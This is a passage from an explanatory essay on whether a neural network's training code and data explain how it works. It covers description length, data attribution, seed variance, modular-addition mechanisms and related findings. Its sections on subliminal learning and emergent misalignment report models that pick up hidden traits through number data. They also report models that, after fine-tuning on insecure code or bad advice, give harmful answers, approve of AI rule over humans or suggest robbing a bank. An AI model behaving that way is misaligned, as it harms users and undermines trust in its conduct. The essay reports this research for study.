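In tests with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens or pixels, the code used ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, it used roughly one bit per weight. Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Finzi and colleagues use the code to estimate epiplexity, the structural information that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

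Qiu and colleagues also use the length of a network's description to limit how much worse the network can do on new text than on its training text. They apply a standard theorem, in which the limit shrinks as the description gets shorter relative to the number of training examples. Even for models with billions of weights, the limit is tight enough to rule out some outcomes. This is the best argument that a count of bits explains something, because it gives a reason why such a network can't merely have memorized its training text, which wouldn't fit in the description.

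However, Bob ends up with the student, not the teacher, so the code describes a different network that performs about as well. For a large batch, Alice would have to search through too many samples to be feasible, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the message without sending it. The message length also never decreases during training, even though a network may later lose some of what it learned early on.

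### Learning and memorizing

The regret doesn't distinguish a rule that also works on new examples from a label the network has merely memorized. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* by subtracting a different quantity. Their *excess description length* is the length of the prequential message minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same number of *new* labels.

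In the example, suppose the final network needs 0.2 bits for each new label, compared with 0.1 for each training label. Then 4,000 new labels would take 800 bits, and the excess description length is 2,300 − 800 = 1,500 bits. The remaining 400 bits of the regret helped predict only the training labels.

Random labels show the difference most clearly. If coin tosses decide all 4,000 labels, each block takes about 1,000 bits to encode, because nothing in the earlier blocks helps to predict it. A large network can still memorize all 4,000 labels, and the regret is then about 4,000 bits, because the weights contain the coin tosses. New labels would also take 4,000 bits (or more, if the network is wrongly confident about them), so the excess description length is about zero, because the network has learned nothing that it can use elsewhere.

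Donoway and colleagues want to use the measure to tell whether further training teaches a language model something new or only brings out an ability it already had. They expect bringing out an ability to take few bits and teaching one to take many. Citing experiments described in a companion paper, they report that first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it needed for the main task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

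### The same weights can have different numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob had started with a network that someone else had already trained on similar examples. The first block might then take 0.1 bits per label, like all the others, and the regret would be close to zero. If training still led to the same final weights, the network would compute its outputs in the same way as before. The regret therefore depends on where training started and how quickly the network learned, and it can't describe how the final network works. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* acknowledges this and defines a simple model as one that a network learns from few examples.

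A small number of bits can also make a large difference to behaviour. Suppose a model can read dates in both British and American order and assigns them equal probability. A single example provides the one bit of information needed to select the order, and this changes how the model reads thousands of later dates. By contrast, a complicated rule for rare cases hardly affects the excess description length. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule saving one bit on 1% of inputs improves the average prediction by only 0.01 bits.

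They state that their measure does not distinguish between mechanisms. A high value may come from something like understanding, from superficial pattern matching or from memorization, and two models with similar values may represent the task quite differently. Finding out which mechanism is at work requires examining the network. ARC's researchers could not have learned from any count of bits from a training run that two neurons in their small network together hold a running maximum.

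## What does the recipe explain well, and how far does it predict behaviour?

Besides giving a short description of a network, a recipe lets people read the training code, change a line of it, swap one dataset for another and train again. Lillicrap and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that knowing the recipe is the best understanding anyone currently has of a large network.

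### The argument for studying the code

The code for a network that recognizes objects or plays Go fits on a few computer screens. Students learn to read it in deep learning courses, and researchers use variants of the same ideas on many other problems. Anyone who has the weights can also compute every signal inside the network for any input. Yet Lillicrap and Kording admit that neither they nor anyone they know understands how the processing works, including how such a network tells a cat from a dog or why it prefers one Go move to another.

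They think the difference is how far each kind of knowledge can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a fact that rules out half of them is practically no help. The rules of good play also have a heavy tail, meaning that after someone has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

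Recognizing objects takes a different kind of knowledge. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. People know similar facts about each of roughly 30,000 categories of objects. No general principle implies these facts, so a network has to get them from its data. Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide the description of a network into principles and data. The principles are the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which fit into a few equations. Someone could read all the data aloud, but a listener wouldn't understand the data as a whole.

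Lillicrap and Kording also argue that knowing how a network learns is useful in practice. A person given only the weights of an image network can do little with it beyond the task it already does. Knowing the architecture, loss and learning rule would also let them train it on other images or find out why training has stalled. Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

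Go is an odd example of knowledge that can't be compressed, since AlphaZero's recipe is short even with its training games included. Go seems to lack a short set of rules that a person could apply at the board. A player can use the three rules for tic-tac-toe to choose a move, but can't use AlphaZero's training code that way, although it is also short. The balloons fit the argument better, because no known short program generates facts of that kind.

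The argument also doesn't rule out explaining parts of a network, or single answers it gives. Lillicrap and Kording say only that the code is the best-understood description *for the moment*. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language in which engineers could write a strong Go network instead of training one.

### Why is this ability there?

The recipe is good for explaining where an ability came from and what different data would have produced. If a language model can translate Finnish, the obvious explanation is that its training text contained Finnish. This explanation requires no knowledge of the weights, and it implies that a model trained without Finnish text would lack the ability.

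A network's history can also explain parts that seem to have no purpose. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks resemble biologists who ignore evolution, because they look for the current function of a structure that may be left over from an earlier stage. One example is class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of images. Researchers had found that they could remove these neurons from a finished network without much harm, so it was unclear why the neurons were there. In *The Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training*, Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that the neurons appear in the first few passes through the data, when the network depends on them, and later recede without quite disappearing. The researchers had to watch the network as it trained to find this, because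 neither the finished network alone nor the training code would have shown it.

A more ambitious hope is to predict the results of training from theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers choose the architecture, data, loss and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. They regard the complexity of the process as the main obstacle to a theory. The theory they expect, which they call learning mechanics, would predict coarse quantities such as a network's average loss on new examples. Part of it already exists in scaling laws, simple formulas that relate the loss to the size of the network and the amount of data. These formulas help engineers decide how to allocate computing time.

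Simon and colleagues compare this to physics, which can describe a gas with a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording considered the same comparison for brains and rejected it, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each neuron may be unique. These views can both be right, since a network's average loss may depend on a few variables even if its answer to a particular question depends on millions of weights. Simon and colleagues want a theory that leaves out some details, which they expect mechanistic interpretability to study, much as biology studies the details of living things.

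Lillicrap and Kording concede that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error. They say that people undeniably understand the training code. This is true of the individual lines, but it is less clear that anyone understands why running them produces a network that works so well.

### Tracing an answer back to the data

Data attribution is the attempt to find out which training examples are responsible for a particular output. The most direct method is to remove an example, train again and compare, but nobody can do this for every passage in a large text collection. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation for language models with up to 52 billion weights. It estimates how much the log-probability of an answer would rise if one passage counted slightly more in training:

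influence ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ gₚ

Here gₐ is the direction of weight change that would raise the log-probability of the answer fastest, and gₚ is the same for the passage. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. If the two directions agree after correcting for this curvature, more training on the passage makes the answer more likely. In the smaller models, the most influential passages often only shared words with the answer, while in the largest they more often had a similar theme.

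Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) go further in *MAGIC*. They fix the seed and the order of the data, then calculate how the final output depends on each example through every training update. Their estimates were close to the results they got when they left out examples and retrained. Ai2's OLMoTrace (2025) is much simpler. It searches a model's whole training text for passages that match an output word for word, which can show where a phrase occurs but not whether that occurrence caused the output.

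These methods identify with some precision which training passages influenced a network, but none of them works from the code and data alone. The influence formula needs the final weights, and the method of Ilyas and Engstrom needs a complete training run. A list of influential passages also doesn't show how the network uses what it learned from them.

Lillicrap and Kording claim that the recipe can be used to make useful predictions about a network as well as useful changes to it. Scaling laws do predict average loss, but it is much harder to predict what a network will do on a new kind of input.

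### One hundred runs on the same data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained a network 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another. Each run started from BERT, a language model from Google, with a small classifier added. Only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples differed between runs.

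All 100 networks correctly answered between 83.6% and 84.8% of new examples of the same kind as their training data (a collection called MNLI). But a network can do well on these examples with the crude shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence consists of words from the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the networks on HANS as well, which includes sentences for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing gives 50% on HANS.

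| Test | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, prepositional phrase added | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, relative clause added | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| HANS, two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| HANS, passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The recipe without the seed was enough to predict a network's MNLI score to within about a percentage point, and even its failure on passive sentences, but not whether it would treat swapping subject and object as a change in meaning. Choosing one run out of 100 takes less than 7 bits, so a few bits of the recipe can determine whether a network always fails on sentences with swapped subject and object or usually gets them right. Nobody can tell by looking at a seed which network it will produce.

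Some of the variation in test accuracy between runs comes from the limited number of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The smaller version's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of test examples was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. This noise can't explain McCoy and colleagues' result, though. HANS has 1,000 sentence pairs of each type, so independent errors on single pairs would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points, whereas the standard deviation for pairs with swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

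*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the 100 networks fall into groups, with those that use syntax and those that use the shortcut in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained to add numbers split in a similar way. Depending on the seed, some learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training, while others did badly on them. But training is fairly stable on the usual measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports few exceptions across ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model, and all 100 versions of BERT similarly got nearly the same score on MNLI.

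Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, trace such results to *underspecification*, which means that several solutions fit the training data about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. They also describe a theory of which solution should win, under idealized conditions. In Bayesian inference, each setting of the weights receives a probability that depends partly on how well it fits n training examples. A region around one solution is then more probable the lower its value of

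ℓn + λ log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a shortcut has a loss 0.001 higher than the correct rule, but a λ that is lower by 10. The shortcut is then more probable up to about 117,000 examples, and the correct rule is more probable after that.

So a prediction is possible in principle, and it explains why more data can change which solution a network ends up with. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training doesn't always find the weights that are most probable in this sense. Measuring the losses and complexities of the two solutions also requires already having both, and reading the dataset doesn't provide them.

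### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a dataset can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. One copy of a language model, the teacher, receives a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats. Then they ask the student 50 different questions about its favourite animal.

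The effect can be large. When Nief and colleagues used wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether the animal could be identified from the numbers. They showed examples to another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and asked it over many rounds to propose a system prompt that might have produced them, telling it each time how well its earlier proposals fitted the data. It never named the animal in 20 attempts, whereas their own method did so in 18 out of 20. Their method replaces the prompt with a string of adjustable numbers and tunes them to maximise the probability that the *original* model assigns to the data. It then asks the same model to put the result into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

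The trait is therefore in the data, but only as a pattern in what this model tends to write. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other prompt makes the data as likely as the true one does. Finding the trait therefore requires a way to interpret the numbers, and in their experiments they used the model itself to do this.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical account of why such training works when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version takes only a few steps. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one small training step changes the student's weights by about ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The inner product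 of this change with Δ is

η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is. Training on numbers can therefore bring the student closer to a teacher that loves cats. However, the derivation doesn't say how far the student moves, or whether it moves far enough to change its answers about animals. It also assumes that the teacher has different weights, while a prompt changes none. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the prompt has nearly the same effect as a fixed vector added to the model's internal signals, and that the student learns a similar vector.

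Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, B and A, whose shared dimension r is called the rank:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α sets the size of the change. In their experiments, preferences for cats passed on best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64. Preferences for dolphins didn't pass on at any rank, and the whole effect disappeared when they trained all the weights directly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with direct training of all the weights, in a much smaller model with 160 million weights.

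*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights before their original training. Tang and colleagues also tested what the two need to have in common, by varying those starting weights and the order of the original training text. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group.

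| What teacher and student had in common | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Common starting weights aren't strictly necessary, but the effect is small without them. Data order also matters a great deal, though a reader of the recipe would hardly look there for a preference for animals.

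Researchers have not settled which feature of the numbers transmits the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. Small Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students with about a billion weights acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier experiments with shuffled numbers had found almost no transmission.

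The easy way to find the cats is to look at how the numbers were generated. Given the original model, the shortest description of this dataset is probably a program that runs the model with the prompt about cats and a seed. A reader would learn much more from that program than from the 10,000 lists of numbers it produces. But even someone who knew the prompt could not be sure how the data would affect the student, because Hu and colleagues recovered the animal from some datasets that had no effect on it.

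### Insecure code and broader harm

Training data can also lead to unexpected behaviour when people can read it, unlike the numbers in subliminal learning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that approved of AI rule over humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original GPT-4o never did.

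Someone who read the training data would have expected the model to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) say the broader effect is surprising because people describe the training task (writing insecure code) and that effect (being generally evil) with quite different concepts.

The code alone doesn't account for the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that training on the same insecure programs had little effect when they appeared as answers to users who wanted them for teaching. It also cites a test of nine openly available models, in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. So the same dataset can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

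Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. In every area, training on wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

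They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. One feature, active mostly on the speech of morally dubious characters, had become much stronger. Adding it to the original model's signals produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' signals suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original training text taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give them, along with those characters' other habits. The first part of this explanation refers to the training text, but they found the evidence for it by examining the network.

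Even good data can have side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a model that was trained on outdated bird names and began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The same paper notes an objection to this line of research, that such narrow datasets are a poor stand-in for ordinary training, where developers would mix in other material.

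Researchers have since found regularities that make predictions easier. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and writing summaries. They trained a model on harmful answers for each combination and tested it on all twelve. The harm spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic, so a model trained on bad medical advice is likely to give bad financial advice too. Anyone who now sees thousands of insecure programs in a dataset would have good reason to expect trouble. But this expectation rests on the results of training other models on similar data, and neither the code nor the data contains those results.

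Zhang and colleagues made finer predictions, for individual questions. They predicted how badly a fine-tuned model would answer each question from the original model's internal signals for that question. This accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but they needed those signals and also had to measure fine-tuned models' answers to other questions to calibrate the predictions.

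### Running the recipe instead of reading it

All these surprises came from recipes that someone knew in full or could have written down. Anyone with enough computing time can find out what such a recipe produces by running it and testing the network.

Running several versions of a recipe also shows which parts matter. Comparing insecure code for careless use with the same code for teaching revealed something that a reader would not have learned from either dataset. Experiments like this support Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the recipe is the right thing to know for making changes. They also show why the claim about predictions needs qualifying, because the researchers had to make the change to learn its effect.

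Testing the trained network is also limited, because it covers only the inputs that someone thinks to try. Tests on the MNLI examples did not show how much McCoy and colleagues' networks differed. When Nief and colleagues left out the default system prompt used in training, their student model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers, so a tester who always left out the prompt would have seen little wrong. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. With 5% bad answers, the misalignment score stayed at zero, but the models' internal feature for dubious characters was already clearly more active than before.

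## What is still unknown about a network whose recipe is fully known?

A language model's recipe includes trillions of words that nobody has read, so it is hard to say exactly what the recipe leaves unexplained. A network that only adds whole numbers avoids this problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 is 17 instead of 130.

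### A table that one line of code generates

One line of Python produces every sum the network could ever meet:

`[(a, b, (a + b) % 113) for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

That makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 examples. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but with one layer. Its roughly 227,000 weights take up about 900 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A program of perhaps five kilobytes, plus the standard libraries, generates the data and trains the network. So the recipe, including the data, is far shorter than the weights, and anyone who can program can read all of it.

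Someone who has read this complete recipe still can't tell how the trained network adds. It might have memorized a table of answers, or it might add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, as most people would.

The code also doesn't show how the number of passes through the data affects what the network learns. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 passes. After about 1,400, it had memorized its training examples but still did badly on the others. It got nearly all of them right only after around 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. If they had set the number of passes to 1,400, the same program would have produced a network that couldn't add.

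### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network places every number on several circles. On the circle with *frequency* k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, so the number x sits at the angle wₖx, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The cosine and sine of this angle are the point's coordinates. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. According to Nanda and colleagues, it adds a and b as follows.

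1. The first weights turn a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, by the identities taught in school trigonometry:

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

3. The last weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
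4. The network adds the scores for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

No step subtracts 113. An angle that goes past a full turn simply ends up in the right place.

Take 60 + 70 at frequency 14. The number 60 sits at 156.1°, with coordinates (−0.914, 0.405), and 70 sits at 242.1°, with coordinates (−0.468, −0.884). The first identity gives

(−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.786

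and the second gives about 0.62. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°, which is where 17 sits.

But one frequency isn't enough. Eight steps at frequency 14 cover 112/113 of a turn, so 25 lands very close to 17 and scores 0.998. Other frequencies separate 25 from 17. The table gives the scores of the right answer and two wrong ones, with all frequencies weighted equally, although their weights differ somewhat in the real network.

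| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The second step requires multiplication, which a network built mostly from weighted sums doesn't obviously do. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to attention, the component that sets how much information a transformer takes from each position in its input. Here the amount depends on cosines and sines of a and b, and it multiplies information that also consists of cosines and sines. Two of the network's four attention heads compute products this way, and the other two amplify the five frequencies.

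### Taking the network apart

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas meant to describe them. The middle layer has 512 neurons, and for 433 of them a simple formula in the cosines and sines of one frequency fitted well. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss on test examples by only 3% and did not reduce accuracy. Replacing the final scores, about 1.4 million numbers across all inputs and answers, with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

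Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Blocking the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines from the middle layer to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73).

Networks trained with four other seeds used the same method with different frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

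Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues trace how the network learned it. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss barely moved on either training or test examples. They took saved versions of the network and measured how well each did if they kept only the five frequencies that the final network uses. By that measure, the network improved steadily during these passes. The sudden jump in test accuracy came later, as the memorized answers faded. They attribute this to weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights a little at every update and so favours solutions that need only small weights. Without it or a similar penalty, their networks never learned to add.

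### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues' method resembles reading a clock, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used another method. Where the Clock adds angles, the *Pizza* averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(wₖ(a − b)/2) · (cos(wₖ(a + b)/2), sin(wₖ(a + b)/2))

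Its direction gives half the summed angle (or the opposite direction, if the first factor is negative). The network then has to double that angle, and it can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that output zero for negative inputs can easily compute absolute values. The score of an answer c becomes

|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and has almost no direction. With 113 numbers and frequency 14, this happens to 60 and 64. The factor for that pair is 0.014, so this frequency contributes next to nothing and the others have to make up for it.

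Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. It did in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they reduced that network's input to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also trained many networks with a setting that mixes constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended towards the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended towards the Clock. The switch came at a higher value of the setting in wider networks. A third group used neither method, since their numbers didn't lie on circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. All of these networks answered every test example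 correctly.

This looked like strong evidence that one dataset can lead to quite different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged part of it in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type. They grouped all first-layer neurons with the same frequency, instead of studying neurons one at a time, and plotted what these neurons receive for every pair of inputs. They found a filled disc in both networks, as the Pizza predicts, though they had expected a circle in the supposed Clock. They also proved that a circle can't occur at this stage under conditions that held in nearly all of their networks. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

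They found a different shape, a torus, in simpler networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. They also cite McCracken and colleagues, who correct Nanda and colleagues' description of individual neurons. In the first layer, a neuron's input is close to a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, without the products that Nanda and colleagues had included. McCracken and colleagues compare the whole method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency narrows the possible answers, and only one answer fits all the frequencies.

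The question may not be settled, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes networks trained with several learning rules to add modulo 31 whose output scores hardly depended on the distance between the two numbers, as one would expect from a Clock. The two findings may both be right, since one concerns the first layer and the other the output, and the networks were built differently. The same paper reports that a set of formulas made for the Clock accounts for 81% of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, and the reverse is equally true, so formulas can fit a network's scores well and still describe the wrong algorithm.

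The circles themselves have held up better. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them and calls them a robust regularity. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a Meta language model that learned arithmetic from ordinary text, uses base-10 addition to work out what time it will be four hours after 18:00. Llama does use waves, but the strong ones repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 20 numbers, which matches decimal digits rather than a 24-hour clock.

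### What each kind of explanation answers

For the network that adds modulo 113, one can set the two accounts side by side.

| Question | Answer from the recipe | Answer from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it add modulo 113 and not 114? | The code generated sums modulo 113 | None |
| Was 60 + 70 among its training examples? | The seed settles it | None |
| Would it have learned to add without weight decay? | No, but one has to run the changed recipe to find out | None |
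| How can it get sums right that it never saw? | None | It adds angles, which works for any pair |
| Which wrong answers come closest to 17? | None | One can calculate them from the cosines |
| What happens if someone removes frequency 35? | None | The right answer keeps four fifths of its score, and 25 comes closer |
| Why these five frequencies? | They follow from the seed and the training process, but the code doesn't show how | None |

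Biologists have long distinguished between how a behaviour works and how it came about. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler had begun to fly south on a particular night in August. One answer is that the bird's body responded to shorter days and a sudden drop in temperature. Another is that warblers that stayed for the winter would have starved, so natural selection favoured those that left. Both answers are true, and neither replaces the other. Two years later Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour. They ask what mechanism produces it, how it develops over the animal's life, what it is good for, and how it evolved. A network's recipe is most informative about how its behaviour developed and what the developers trained it for, but it leaves out the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

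The comparison with evolution isn't exact, because each network goes through its own training, while a warbler inherits the results of selection. But the work on grokking fits Tinbergen's scheme well. Nanda and colleagues had to know the mechanism before they could describe how the ability developed, because they needed to know which frequencies to measure.

Carl Craver and other philosophers have also developed the idea of mechanistic explanation in neuroscience, where it is familiar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies their ideas to neural networks. Millière and Buckner write that staring at a language model's learning objective, architecture or parameters won't reveal how it does what it does. They use the term *re-description fallacy* for the mistake of thinking that such questions can be settled by saying that a model "only" predicts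 the next word or multiplies matrices.

They also draw on James Woodward, who understands causes in terms of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. An explanation should therefore let someone work out what would have happened if things had been different. A recipe lets someone work out what would have happened if the recipe had been different, at least with the help of more training runs.

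If the weights stay fixed, no change to the dataset or the training code affects the network's answers. By Woodward's definition, the recipe isn't a direct cause of any answer, because it acts only through the weights. The parts of the finished network are direct causes, and one can use the algorithm to predict what would happen if someone changed them. For example, one can work out by hand from the table of scores that removing frequency 35 cuts the lead of 17 over 25 from 3.6 to 1.6, while someone with only the recipe would not know that the network uses frequency 35.

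Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network. It must be about the network itself (model-level), refer to things that really exist in it (ontic), follow the causes step by step (causal-mechanistic), and make claims that a test could refute (falsifiable). The recipe does well on falsifiability, since anyone can run it and compare the weights, but it fails the model-level condition because its chain of causes stops at the weights.

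The angle account meets the conditions, including falsifiability. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results count against part of it, and researchers could check those results by examining the same networks. Nanda and colleagues also came close to testing what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *explanatory faithfulness* when they replaced 433 neurons. An account is faithful if its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. Matching outputs aren't enough, because a different method could produce them.

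However, faithfulness alone is too easy to achieve, because an exact copy of the network matches it at every layer and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for compression as well.

### If the recipe settles everything, what is missing?

A defender of the argument from completeness can accept all of this and still object that every answer in the table's right-hand column follows logically from the recipe, so researchers who examine weights may only be working out what the recipe already implied.

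The training code and data imply how the network computes, but knowing them doesn't help much in understanding it. Similarly, the axioms of arithmetic imply that there are infinitely many primes, but someone can know every axiom and still wonder whether the primes run out. They need a proof, which adds nothing to what the axioms imply but lets a person see that this consequence follows.

The dispute about clocks and pizzas shows how wide this gap can be. Zhong and colleagues had written the training code, had the complete data and had trained the networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had the same trained networks. How the networks compute followed logically from what each team had, yet one team concluded that the networks used two different algorithms and the other that they used one. To argue for either view, they had to decide which neurons to group and which quantities to plot, which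 the recipe doesn't specify. Running the recipe again wouldn't have settled the dispute, because it would only have reproduced the numbers they already had.

A reasoner with unlimited time and memory would need no explanation of the network, because it would see all the consequences of the training code and data at once. It would also need no explanation of a pump if it knew the positions of the pump's atoms and the laws of physics, but engineers' explanations of pumps are still useful.

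The objection also proves too much, because the weights imply the algorithm as strictly as the recipe does, and more directly. If implying an explanation were the same as giving one, a bare list of weights would explain the network, and there would be no reason to mention the training code.

### Deriving the circles from the training rule

However, someone might derive the algorithm from the recipe, much as mathematicians prove theorems from axioms. Several researchers have partly done this for modular addition.

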